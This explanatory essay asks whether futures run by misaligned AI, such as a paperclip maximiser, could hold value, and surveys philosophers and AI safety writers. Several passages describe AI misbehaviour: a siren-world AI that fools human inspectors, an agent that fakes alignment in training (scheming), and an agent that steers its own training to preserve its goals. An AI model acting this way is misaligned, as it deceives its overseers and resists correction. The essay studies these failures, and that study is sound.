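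In *37 Minutes with Lorraine Besser*, Raymond (2025) talks with Besser about her book *The Art of the Interesting*, which recommends novel and challenging experiences as a neglected part of a good life. Her academic work applies the idea to much harder cases, those of patients who have Alzheimer's disease or are barely conscious. According to *Do All Interesting Experiences Add to the Quality of Life?*, a response to one of her papers, people usually judge these patients' lives by whether they can still act as agents or feel pleasure. Besser challenges both standards.

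A torturer may find a victim's reactions fascinating, but few people would say that this improves the torturer's life. In *Engagement, Experience, and Value*, Besser (2023) replied to her critics with an account of all-things-considered value and what the interesting contributes to it. If interest is only one part of that value, the torturer's fascination could be worth something to the torturer but count for very little against everything else.

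The good Besser describes is found only in experiences. If the optimiser and its machines feel nothing, the paperclip galaxy contains none of that good, even if its archive contains clever physics.

In *What Is Interesting?*, Stephen Grimm (2011) starts from questions instead of experiences. He asks what makes some topics epistemically interesting, and connects this with what most deserves our intellectual attention. He observes that finding out the truth seems to matter more on some topics than on others. Measures of information can't explain why. Suppose someone gives even odds to there being life under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, and also to an odd number of people having sneezed in Paris on 3 May 1911. The answer to either question would give them exactly 1 bit of information, but hardly anyone would find the two equally worth knowing.

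We can partly explain the difference without mentioning value. The discovery of life on Europa would help to answer many other questions, such as how easily life begins, while the sneezes would not. But a complete record of every sneeze in history would also answer an enormous number of questions, nearly all of them about sneezes. To explain why that record is still dull, we have to say that those questions matter less.

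### Worlds that nobody sees

An archive with no readers could still have value if some things are good without an audience. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, denied that anything is. He thought that nothing is good unless it is related to human existence, "or at least to some consciousness or feeling", and that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human could ever contemplate. He knew that people devote their lives to art or knowledge without thinking about who will benefit, but he expected them to agree, once they saw the alternatives clearly, that these are worth seeking only as far as they lead to happiness or the perfection of human life.

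In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore replied to Sidgwick that it is rational to produce beauty even if no one could ever see it. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that no human being has ever seen or ever could. One has all the mountains, sunsets and stars they most admire, in perfect proportion, and the other is a single heap of filth. Moore thought it better for the beautiful world to exist, and he thought we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing better with our efforts. Sidgwick had claimed that unseen beauty was worth nothing, so even a little value would refute him.

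We can run the same test on interest by comparing a planet full of canyons, fossils and rare crystals with a planet of uniform gravel. *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a more extreme version. Two lifeless planets look like the same dull rock, but one has copies of every museum and library on Earth buried at its centre, where nobody will ever find them. One participant would choose the planet with the museums if all else were equal, but not if it cost five dollars. Another gave the buried museums no value.

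Moore's test has two weaknesses. Imagining a world is a little like seeing it, so a reader's preference may come from having just pictured the two worlds. Moore also describes the worlds by how people react to them, one containing what we most admire and the other what most disgusts us. A creature with different tastes might prefer the second. The test may therefore show only that people care about unseen things of a kind they would like to see.

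Moore thought unseen things could have value, but he didn't rank them highly. In a later chapter, *The Ideal*, he wrote that the most valuable things we know, by far, are certain states of consciousness, roughly the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. Sidgwick would consider the optimiser's unread archive worthless, while Moore would value it much less than the pleasure of reading it.

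### Wolfram and Yudkowsky

In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram pressed Yudkowsky on why conscious states should matter so much more than anything else. *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories*, a LessWrong post, quotes an AI-generated transcript of the conversation. Yudkowsky said that the universe "gets a little darker" whenever someone dies from a bullet or old age, even though the atoms carry on as before. Wolfram agreed "viscerally" but had trouble with the claim scientifically. To him it sounded spiritual, as if human attributes were sacred. He said that ethics is about how humans feel, and that he saw no abstract way to determine what should happen. He suggested that some people might think the planet more important than the humans on it.

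These doubts rest on what Wolfram calls the principle of computational equivalence, the idea that a vast range of natural and artificial systems carry out equally sophisticated computations. In *Q&A about Future of Science and Technology*, he gives the example of a neural network that has learned to make pictures people recognise. If we scramble the numbers it learned, its output will mean nothing to us, but Wolfram thinks the computation will be just as sophisticated. Wolfram (2023) made a similar point earlier about ChatGPT in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* An untrained network would still produce some kind of text, but it has to build on what people have written to produce text that people find meaningful.

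People can mistake complicated natural processes for minds. Wolfram tells how Guglielmo Marconi picked up eerie sounds on his radio. They came from the Earth's upper atmosphere, but Nikola Tesla thought they were messages from Martians.

Sophisticated computation is about as value-free as a standard for "interesting" could be, but the weather on a dead planet would already meet it. By that standard, an optimiser could hardly make the galaxy more or less interesting than it was before life began. To avoid this result, someone has to say which computations matter. For technology, Wolfram himself relies on human purposes to decide what is useful, and says it isn't clear what else could do so.

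Yudkowsky can grant that no measurement in physics singles out people, since people still care about each other and can act on that. In *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, one listener complained that whenever Yudkowsky warned that AI would do bad things, Wolfram responded with something like "well what is 'bad' really". The listener thought it would be enough to ask whether we would like the arrangements of matter an AI would steer towards. A commenter under the post that quotes the transcript agreed that nobody has to solve ethics before setting policy.

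The post makes the bolder claim that there can be some objective truth about what is valuable, because different people can run the same thought experiment and agree on the result. But their agreement might show only that human minds are alike. The post itself argues that a superintelligent AI would not share our values, so we couldn't expect it to agree.

Wolfram's point counts against anyone who hopes to derive the value of a future from its physics. Someone who openly judges by human standards avoids this objection but faces another problem, because human standards differ.

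### Better than nothing?

*Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* began with a choice between two disasters. In one, all life in the solar system dies except an intelligent AI that makes paperclips. In the other, the AI dies too. People who preferred the AI were then asked to compare it with a single bacterium, a sea full of trilobites, and a population of early human ancestors.

The answers had little in common. One participant liked the idea of paperclips as a memorial, because humans had invented them. Another looked forward to the AI's triumphs in physics and logistics. A third judged the AI's life by whether they would enjoy living it themselves, and said it wasn't worth living. Several mostly considered a different question, whether life might evolve again if nothing stopped it.

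One participant proposed weighing several theories of value, and thought the AI could do tolerably well on many of them. It would satisfy its desires, learn, grow, and make scientific advances. It might also feel pleasure, if pleasure helped it make paperclips. Someone objected that it might have desires it could never satisfy, such as a desire to convert parts of a multiverse that it couldn't reach.

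We can make the disagreement more exact by comparing five galaxies:

- Flourishing: a huge population of happy people with varied lives, friendships, art and science.
- Bliss: the same number of identical minds, each perfectly content, free of pain, and wanting only to stay that way.
- Feuding: the same number of people, with intrigue, great art, war and slavery. They have slightly more pleasure than pain, and satisfy slightly more desires than they frustrate.
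- Paperclips: one optimiser that feels nothing, with its paperclips and its archive.
- Empty: gas, dust and rock.

The scores below, out of 100, are guesses at the ratings a supporter of each theory might give. The empty galaxy always gets 0.

| Galaxy | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list | Perfectionism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Bliss | 100 | 70 | 20 | 5 |
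| Feuding | 2 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Paperclips | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paperclip galaxy gets its few points only if we generously assume that desire theorists count the optimiser's desires and that supporters of the other two theories give some credit for scientific achievement by a machine. Someone who thinks that only human nature can be perfected would give the galaxy 0.

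### Comparing only where the theories agree

One way out of the dilemma is to rank one future above another only if every theory does. Five galaxies make ten pairs, and these are the results:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Flourishing is better than feuding, paperclips or empty | Holds on all four theories |
| Bliss is better than paperclips or empty | Holds on all four theories |
| Feuding is better than paperclips or empty | Holds on all four theories |
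| Paperclips are better than empty | Holds on three, but hedonism has a tie |
| Flourishing against bliss | Undecided, because hedonism favours bliss and the others favour flourishing |
| Bliss against feuding | Undecided, with two theories on each side |

Seven of the ten comparisons hold on all four theories, which is a lot given that the theories differ about what is good. But both undecided cases are choices between more pleasure and more variety, where someone would want to know how much interest is worth. In another case, all four theories rank the less interesting option higher. They put bliss above paperclips, even though the optimiser's archive would teach a visitor more than any number of identical contented minds.

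The agreement is also fragile. If the people in the feuding galaxy had slightly more pain than pleasure, hedonists would rank it below both paperclips and the empty galaxy, and only five comparisons would come out the same on every theory. The score for bliss depends on whether identical experiences count separately. Sidgwick held that the equal happiness of any other person is equally desirable, which suggests that each of the identical minds counts in full. If they all counted as one mind, the bliss galaxy would score almost nothing, and even the feuding galaxy would rank above it on every theory.

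A fifth theory comes from the philosopher David Benatar, whom one participant in the debate mentioned. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone misses out. A follower of Benatar would rank the flourishing galaxy below the empty one because it contains some pain. With this theory on the list, the only comparison that every theory still clearly supports is that flourishing is better than feuding. Most people would want to leave Benatar's theory off the list, but to do so they must judge that he is wrong about what is good.

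### Weighing theories and asking a panel

The participant who wanted to weigh several theories suggested a less demanding method. Each person multiplies a galaxy's score on each theory by how confident they are in that theory, and adds up the results. Suppose someone is torn between hedonism, with a probability of h, and perfectionism, with a probability of 1 − h. They should prefer bliss to feuding if

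100h + 5(1 − h) > 2h + 50(1 − h)

which is true when h is above about 0.31. So someone who is 40% confident in hedonism would choose bliss, and someone who is 20% confident would choose the feuding galaxy.

This gives an answer in every case, but the answer depends on the scale. Perfectionists have no reason to think that their 50 points equal 50 points of pleasure. If we double all the perfectionist scores, their ranking stays the same, but a person now needs to be about 48% confident in hedonism to choose bliss. So someone who is 40% confident in hedonism would switch to the feuding galaxy, even though neither the facts nor their confidence in the theories had changed.

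Small scores can also add up. One participant was tempted to let the AI die too, because anyone who chose to save it might then face a "proof" that enough paperclip maximisers outweigh a few humans. By the desire-theory scores, 91 paperclip galaxies would be better than one flourishing galaxy. The same participant suggested that perhaps no amount of unseen beauty could outweigh good lives. A similar rule for paperclip maximisers would block the proof, but it would be another judgement about value.

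A panel of people could compare the futures directly, without stating a theory of value. It would immediately reject a galaxy of slightly rearranged silverware. But the organisers would have to decide how the votes determine the outcome. If the people in Oishi's survey were the panel and the most popular kind of life won, happy lives would beat interesting, or "psychologically rich", ones in all nine countries. If the panel instead divided the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars in proportion to the votes, psychologically rich lives would get between 7 and 17 billion of them.

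The organisers would also have to decide when to ask. The essayist who preferred the feuding galaxy first read Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* while lonely and unhappy. Huxley meant its comfortable, shallow society as a warning, but to the essayist it sounded like relief. The same person might vote for comfort in a bad year and adventure in a good one, and the organisers would need a reason to trust one vote over the other.

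## What would it mean for people alive now to value such a future?

Someone who would vote for comfort in a bad year and adventure in a good one might try to work out which they would choose after learning more and thinking it over. That means predicting how a human judgement would develop, which people often confuse with predicting what an AI would do with the galaxy.

### Two ways of looking ahead

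We can find out what the universe would contain by following an AI's goal to its end state, and what a person would think of it on reflection by following that person's judgement. Someone who admires a paperclip maximiser's first thousand years of science, and concludes that they value the future it will bring, has looked at only 0.00001% of ten billion years and needs to follow the AI's goal further. The claim that wiser people could come to love paperclips, even if they seem pointless now, is a guess about human reflection, and the AI's example doesn't support it. The AI wants paperclips because of how it was built, and it would want them however well or badly it reflected.

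People can have a stake in a future they can't picture. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagined a hunter-gatherer called Fred who may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is. Fred still wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips. This seems right, since Fred presumably wants his children to live, and they are part of the solar system.

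### Four tests

The quickest way to find out whether people value a future is to describe it and see how they react, but whoever writes the description can steer the result. "A mind that solved physics and guarded its discoveries for ten billion years" and "10^44 identical pieces of bent wire" could both describe the paperclip galaxy. Descriptions also convey anything really new poorly, because they have to use words the listener already knows. People react in much the same way to a billion happy lives as to a million, because they picture a few faces in either case.

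A long visit would correct many false impressions, but a visitor sees very little of a galaxy. Suppose one star in a million has a prison where people suffer horribly, which makes 100,000 prisons among the Milky Way's 100 billion stars. A visitor who saw a different star every day for fifty years would see about 18,000 of them, and would have less than a 2% chance of finding a prison. Being a visitor also affects how someone judges a place. Visitors may be homesick for the first year, or love a city they would hate to live in. In the paperclip galaxy, a visitor would also give the archive a reader, which it didn't have before.

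Extrapolated judgement is what people would think if they knew more, thought longer and reflected under good conditions. It could take account of the prisons that a visitor missed. But nobody can carry out the extrapolation, so anyone can claim that its result supports them. Yudkowsky thought that in everyday life people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. It is also unclear whether a judgement that Fred would reach only after decades of education shows what he values now.

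The last test is whether people approve of the future after the AI has changed them. An AI that could edit minds could make everyone as devoted to paperclips as Greg Egan's character Peer is to table legs, or make them love an empty galaxy. Any future could pass this test, so we can't use it to judge between them.

We can't reject every judgement that comes from a changed mind, because education changes minds too. But after education, a person's judgement still depends on what the future is like. A well-informed visitor who found prisons everywhere would have given a worse verdict, whereas the edited person would have approved anyway. Much ordinary persuasion falls in between, so this distinction won't settle every case, but it lets us reject approval that an AI gets by adjusting people until they say yes.

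### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky wanted to use extrapolated judgement as the starting instruction for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had the characters they wish they had, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. He called the result humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

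In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he said without helping him. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve. He says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. Fred hopes to become less hateful, and if he did, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated wishes.

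He used three rough quantities to describe how far such predictions can be trusted:

- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. For example, Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible.

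Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In his example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. With this lower threshold for prevention, people could agree strongly enough to rule out a galaxy of paperclips even if they never agreed on whether a galaxy of bliss is better than one full of feuding and great art.

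The proposal was only a starting point, since people's extrapolated wishes might be for the AI to replace itself with something quite different, or to shut down. Yudkowsky also warned that the essay was provisional and that he might scrap the idea in 2005. He thought speculating about what humanity would turn out to want was so distracting that he charged members of his mailing list $10 for 48 hours of it.

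### Whose judgement, and how far?

Yudkowsky would start with the billions of people alive when the AI is switched on, and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees later. This leaves out the dead, people not yet born, and any AIs. He considered extrapolating each person separately and giving everyone their own wish. But a six-month-old baby has no wish to become a human adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own mind might turn it into a kind of super-infant. He also thought a collective could later choose to give every individual control, whereas separate individuals could not redesign the arrangement between them.

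Yudkowsky worried that a collective could turn out to be cruel. Perhaps only 20% of people would be nice, even after extrapolation, and the other 80% might let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by allowing it. He refused to prohibit this in advance with a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote ten. Instead, the programmers could appoint a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it.

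The result also depends on how far the AI extrapolates, and in what order. Two people who read the same philosophy and history books in different orders might end up with different views. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each best by its own standards. He didn't mind, provided they were all good places to live. But checking this requires a standard for what makes a place good to live in. Choosing whose reflection counts, and how much of it, is also a judgement about value, so this method doesn't resolve the dilemma about defining "interesting" without a theory of value.

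When people's wishes fail to converge, the AI would leave the options open and wait for humanity to decide. If their wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would stop safely and visibly. It would consider how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky gave no formula for this. If we multiply numbers by strength, the 10% win when each of them cares more than six times as much. The minority in Oishi's survey who chose a psychologically rich life could therefore have far more influence than a simple vote would give them, if they cared about it intensely and the majority only mildly preferred happiness.

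### A future designed to pass inspection

A Last Judge has to look at a future and decide whether it is good. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong explains how this can go wrong. He imagines an evil AI that must honestly carry out whatever plan people approve and can choose only which future worlds to show them. It designs a siren world, which looks irresistibly attractive but hides terrible suffering.

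A universe is far more complicated than any method of inspecting it. The inspector's values, questions and checks form a fixed set of criteria, so the AI can design a world that meets them all and fill whatever they don't cover with as much misery as possible.

Armstrong imagines how a siren world might win him over. It would look confusing and a little frightening at first, with a hint of something worth pursuing. As he explored, he would find patterns, and then insights into what makes a life good. Each doubt would lead to a new discovery that resolved it, and he could happily go on like this for years. The siren world would be extremely interesting, because it would give its visitor steady compression progress. The visitor would also feel that they were becoming wiser. A long visit would therefore make things worse, since the visitor couldn't tell from how it felt whether they were reflecting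 well or being led.

A siren world is a danger even if nobody sets out to build one, because a search through all possible futures for the one that inspectors like best could find it. Armstrong thinks a more likely result is a marketing world, which contains no hidden evil but is designed entirely to *seem* good. He compares a superintelligence in charge of happy, free people with one in charge of mindless puppets that it can make do anything. An observer who scores both worlds on apparent happiness will rate the puppets higher, because genuinely happy people don't spend their time proving that they are happy.

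We can use made-up numbers to see how the danger grows. Suppose that one random world in ten million is superb, and that one in a billion is a marketing world, which scores higher than any superb one. We pick the highest-scoring world.

| Worlds searched | Chance of finding a superb world | Chance of finding a marketing world |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 billion | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

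A search of ten billion worlds should turn up about a thousand superb worlds and ten marketing worlds. Someone who picked one of these at random would have a 99% chance of getting a superb world, but picking the one with the highest score would almost certainly yield a marketing world.

Armstrong therefore recommends searching less thoroughly. People could pick at random among the worlds they find acceptable, or take the first acceptable one. They could also limit themselves to a few realistic choices. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions lead to only about 33 million futures, which probably don't include a marketing world unless one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that seeks approval. This advice is sensible, but it depends on worlds that look acceptable usually being acceptable. An ordinary world can also have prisons that nobody notices, even if nobody has tried to hide them.

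One commenter said this problem was why they had never considered showing people a world through some kind of window as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition. Extrapolation has an advantage, because the AI works out what people would want instead of showing them finished worlds to approve. But to extrapolate someone's views, the AI has to decide which facts and arguments they would meet, and in what order. If it chose these for their effect on the answer, it could mislead the extrapolated person just as a siren world misleads a visitor.

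### Worth visiting

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* suggests another way to compare civilisations. If we met aliens who also wanted a steady supply of new things to learn, the two civilisations might be "mutually worthy of tourism". New alien art would be unlike anything we had seen before, but it would follow rules we could come to appreciate, and we could recognise it as good.

This standard rules out the paperclip galaxy, because a human tourist might enjoy the archive but the optimiser would visit Earth only for its metal. It also rules out the galaxy of identical blissful minds, because one visit would show a tourist everything there. The feuding galaxy meets the standard very well, and its nobles might enjoy visiting Earth.

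An alien civilisation could be interesting to visit and still keep slaves. Aliens who got bored exactly as we do might use their taste for novelty to invent new tortures. Tourism therefore tests only whether two civilisations would interest each other. Yudkowsky didn't think boredom was enough by itself, and suggested that we might want to be friends with aliens who had also evolved sympathy and consciousness.

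### Futures run by other minds

Several writers have asked how good a future run by something other than humans would be, and their answers differ widely, partly because they start from different assumptions.

In 2022 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, sorted futures into seven grades and gave rough odds for several scenarios. The last column shows his odds if humans somehow never build superintelligence. In that case, he thought there was an 80% chance that aliens or their AIs would eventually overpower us, so most of these figures describe futures that other minds control.

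| Grade | Meaning | Approximate chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but still wonderful by present standards | 15% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling our part of the universe with fairly happy present-day lives | 21% |
| Conscious "meh" | Worse than that but no worse than nothing, with plenty of experience | 15% |
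| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no experience | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than nothing | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as possible | About 0% |

Soares called these numbers off-the-cuff. He expected the best results from humans with a superintelligence that shared their ideals, followed by humans without a superintelligence, a random alien species, and finally a misaligned AI. He guessed that much of the value would be lost at each step. Evolution might give aliens some values like ours, but he expected a misaligned AI to leave a wasteland. He was also about 90% sure that if people made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% would be conscious.

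He wanted human values to mature and didn't want to impose present human tastes on the future. He hoped we would meet aliens who challenged our idea of what is good. He thought it plausible that people would, on reflection, value aliens with no experiences at all, if they had a rich history and a strange culture and were good company. On this view, being interesting accounts for much of the value that others attribute to consciousness. He treated excitement at the thought of meeting such aliens as a fallible clue to what people would favour on reflection. The clue is weak, though, because a siren world would also be exciting.

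In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would make good successors to humanity, and called this perhaps the most important question in moral philosophy at the time. Many people think we should be as happy for our AI descendants as for our children, whatever they choose to do. Christiano replied that an AI might be less like a child than like an automated PepsiCo, which would spread through the universe maximising its own version of profit.

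Christiano's example of a good successor was a civilisation that evolved inside a computer simulation of Earth. People would show it the real world and hand over control. He found the golden rule very compelling, and suggested giving the simulated people control only as far as they would do the same for others in our position. His view therefore assumes that a successor's willingness to treat others fairly can matter more than whether it shares our particular tastes. A critic objected that predicting what the simulated people would do might be as difficult as building an aligned AI. Christiano thought that we could run many simulations and even ask some of the simulated people for help. Another participant remarked that many people might welcome a strange and wonderful AI civilisation but very few would want a boring one, so the judgement must still depend on some of our values.

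In 2024 Matthew Barnett argued that an unaligned AI might create about as much value as an aligned one, at least for a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being, whether or not the satisfied minds are human or have desires like ours. He pointed out that wanting a paperclip is hardly more arbitrary than wanting a luxury watch. He expected that sophisticated minds would become conscious fairly naturally, and that AIs trained on human writing would pick up many human concepts of value. He also doubted that humans with aligned AI would try to fill the universe with happy minds, since few people are total utilitarians and most would spend their wealth on themselves and their families.

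Barnett and Soares differ greatly over consciousness. Suppose that an aligned and an unaligned future contain the same number of equally satisfied machine minds, and that only conscious minds count. If all the minds in both futures are conscious, the two are equally good. If all the minds in the aligned future are conscious but only 1% of those in the unaligned future are, the unaligned future is worth a hundredth as much. Neither writer has strong evidence, because there is no widely accepted test for machine consciousness. The minds might also suffer. Someone in the discussion of Christiano's question noted that an AI indifferent to suffering might build workers that felt pain, if pain was the simplest way to control them.

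Barnett thought that alignment was clearly valuable for people alive now, because an unaligned AI might kill them, and his argument doesn't imply that they should welcome one. He mainly denied that losing the human species would be an enormous further loss beyond all those deaths.

Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay *Being nicer than Clippy* also separates the worry that AIs will kill people and take what belongs to them from the worry that they will use the future for something worthless. ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser.) He imagines a group of law-abiding, kind people who spend their spare money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens. In a liberal society this is their own business, as stamp collecting would be. Carlsmith also thinks it plausible that someone who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip-makers, with no suffering and very little happiness,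 should mostly leave it alone.

He assumes that other agents' preferences deserve some weight of their own, even when what they want is pointless. He doesn't let those preferences decide everything, because some agents are sadists. A commenter under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* explains a similar attitude with cows. People care a little about whether actual cows get what they want, not just about whether the world contains beautiful cow-shaped objects. Similarly, someone can respect the paperclip-makers without finding paperclips interesting or thinking they improve the universe. This argument protects the universe-filling optimiser much less, because it used other people's planets to make its paperclips.

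MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more worried about futures that look good. In *No Easy Eutopia* they argue that even a future most people would call a utopia might fall far short of the best one possible. If its people were free, healthy and rich but mistreated digital minds, for instance, a single moral mistake could destroy most of its value. This is especially likely if the value of a future is the product of several factors instead of their sum. A future that scored 80% on each of ten factors would then achieve only about 11% of the possible value, because

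0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

If the factors were averaged, the same future would score 80%. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view fussy if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best. Soares's optimism about aligned superintelligence doesn't directly contradict their view, because by "aligned" he means aimed at what we would *ideally* want, and they doubt that people will easily reach a future that close to the ideal. By their standard, a future can be interesting, and even pleasant, and still lack most of the value it could have had.

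### Would someone from the year 1000 value the present?

We can try the four tests on a future that has already happened. Yudkowsky suggested something similar in 2004, when he wondered whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the year 2000. Many people who wanted to abolish slavery would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and might have reconsidered abolition if it led to them. He expected some feature of any really good future to horrify us in the same way.

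An English monk in the year 1000 might react in opposite ways to two accurate descriptions of our world. If we told him that fewer than one child in twenty now dies before the age of five, he would probably think that God had blessed us. If we told him that many people never pray and that a few governments could burn whole cities in an afternoon, he might think the end of the world was near.

A long visit would fascinate him. He might spend a year studying aeroplanes, dentistry and printed books alone. But he could be fascinated and appalled at once, like a modern historian at a public execution. He would also overlook a great deal. Unless someone took him to a factory farm, for example, he might go home thinking that we treat animals much as his neighbours did.

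His extrapolated judgement is much harder to guess. If he learned modern biology and history, he might lose his faith, or he might keep it and conclude that we had lost something more important than life. He would probably say he wished to be a more faithful monk, and an AI that followed this wish might never arrive at anything like our values. A slave from the same village might give a different answer. About a tenth of the people recorded in England in 1086 were slaves, and they would plausibly value a law against slavery sooner than their owners would.

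The last test is to bring a baby from the year 1000 to the present and raise it here. The child would almost certainly grow up to approve of modern life about as much as the rest of us do. But a baby born today and raised in the year 1000 would probably have approved of much of medieval life. Here are the likely results, compared with those for the paperclip galaxy:

| Test | The present, judged by people from 1000 | The paperclip galaxy, judged by people now |
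|---|---|---|
| Description | Depends on what we mention | Most people reject it |
| Long visit | Fascinating, with mixed approval | Interesting until they finish the archive |
| Extrapolated judgement | Uncertain, and perhaps different for monk and slave | Very probably rejection |
| Approval after change | Yes, if we raise them here | Yes, if the AI wants it |

This is uncomfortable for us as well as the monk. We grew up in the present, so our approval of it comes partly from the last test, which is the least reliable. We can't assume that history improved people's judgement because the people it produced are pleased with the result.

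Some changes since the year 1000 do better than that. The monk, the slave and the slave's owner would all have wanted their children to survive, their harvests not to fail and their toothache to stop. They would have wanted these things before anyone educated them, and very probably afterwards too. People from the year 1000 would therefore find a good deal in the present that they valued by their own standards, along with much that would shock them. People alive now would find nothing comparable in the paperclip galaxy, except perhaps the answers to some questions in physics, and they would not be alive to read them.

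## Could an AI come to have a goal that leaves something interesting?

The paperclip galaxy offers people so little because its optimiser's only goal is to make paperclips. An AI with a different goal might leave them much more. Training might give it such a goal by accident, the AI might be clever enough to reject a dull goal, or its makers might choose an interesting one.

### Human values with a piece missing

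If an AI got its goal by accident, the best case would be a goal that keeps most human values and loses a few. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky warned that even this could ruin the future. He imagined a mind with almost every human value except boredom, which might find one wonderful experience and replay it forever.

Another of Yudkowsky's imagined minds wants the feelings that people enjoy, but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, without ever doing either. Another keeps every human value except the value people place on experience itself. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether such a mind was possible. He thought that leaving out any one of several values could make the future worthless, but not that this was true of every value.

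Yudkowsky would mourn all of these futures, but they aren't equally dull. A visitor would find nothing new in the replayed experience after the first time. The mind that makes real discoveries would fill an archive that a visitor could study for centuries, and would keep adding to it because it values discovery for its own sake. An AI could therefore lose a value that many people consider essential and still leave something interesting in the literal sense.

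Yudkowsky wasn't asking for a familiar future. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings who pursued pleasures he couldn't imagine. But he thought such a galaxy would come about only if someone who wanted it had a hand in shaping the future. In a comment under the essay, he guessed how likely other minds were to share some human traits:

| Trait | Alien species that evolved | Paperclip maximiser |
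|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| Boredom that demands a steady supply of novelty | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humour | Low | Low |

The last column is for an AI that arose from self-improving code or careless programming. He gave short reasons for some of his guesses about aliens but none for his guesses about AIs.

The damage from a missing value also depends on how the AI pursues its goal. An AI that never learned to care about variety, but asked people before doing anything irreversible, would hear complaints long before it filled a galaxy with one experience.

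### How rare are near misses?

*Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?* argues that training is unlikely to come anywhere near human values by accident. Training and evolution both shape minds blindly, so they keep the first goal that works well enough. Evolution favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, but it gave our ancestors a liking for sex rather than a wish to spread their genes, which no chimpanzee could have understood. The paper expects simple goals to beat near misses to human values in the same way, making a near miss extremely unlikely.

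We can put made-up numbers on this. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that a goal whose shortest description has L bits starts with a weight of 2^−L. A dull goal takes 100 bits, and a near miss takes 10,000. Even if there are 2^9,000 different near misses, their total weight is only

2^9,000 × 2^−10,000 = 2^−1,000

The one dull goal has a weight of 2^−100, which is 2^900 times as much.

But a goal also has to produce the behaviour that training rewards. Suppose the near misses pass every test, and the dull goal has a 50% chance of failing each one. Each test halves the dull goal's weight on average, and 900 tests cancel its advantage. Modern models go through far more tests than that. The argument therefore depends on the author's further assumption that the simpler goals would do just as well in training.

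In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they later moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so training had not distinguished between them.

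An agent could also pass the tests by deception. If it wanted paperclips but understood that it was in training, it might behave as its makers wished until it was free to do otherwise. AI safety researchers call this deceptive alignment or scheming. Ordinary tests would never reduce such an agent's weight, so the dull goal would keep its full advantage of 2^900.

### Does training favour simple goals?

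One commenter under the 2022 post objected that real training selects for something closer to simple programs that can run in the time available, not just for short descriptions. If an agent forms inside the model during training, it may steer the rest of the training to preserve itself. Goals that appear early would then have an advantage, regardless of their complexity.

The commenter thought that an AI formed in this way might carry many different nonhuman values into the future. A galaxy divided among a thousand such values would have more variety than one full of paperclips, but each value might lead to only one kind of product. There would be more than a thousand kinds only if the AI valued novelty, or if its values conflicted in ways that kept it inventing.

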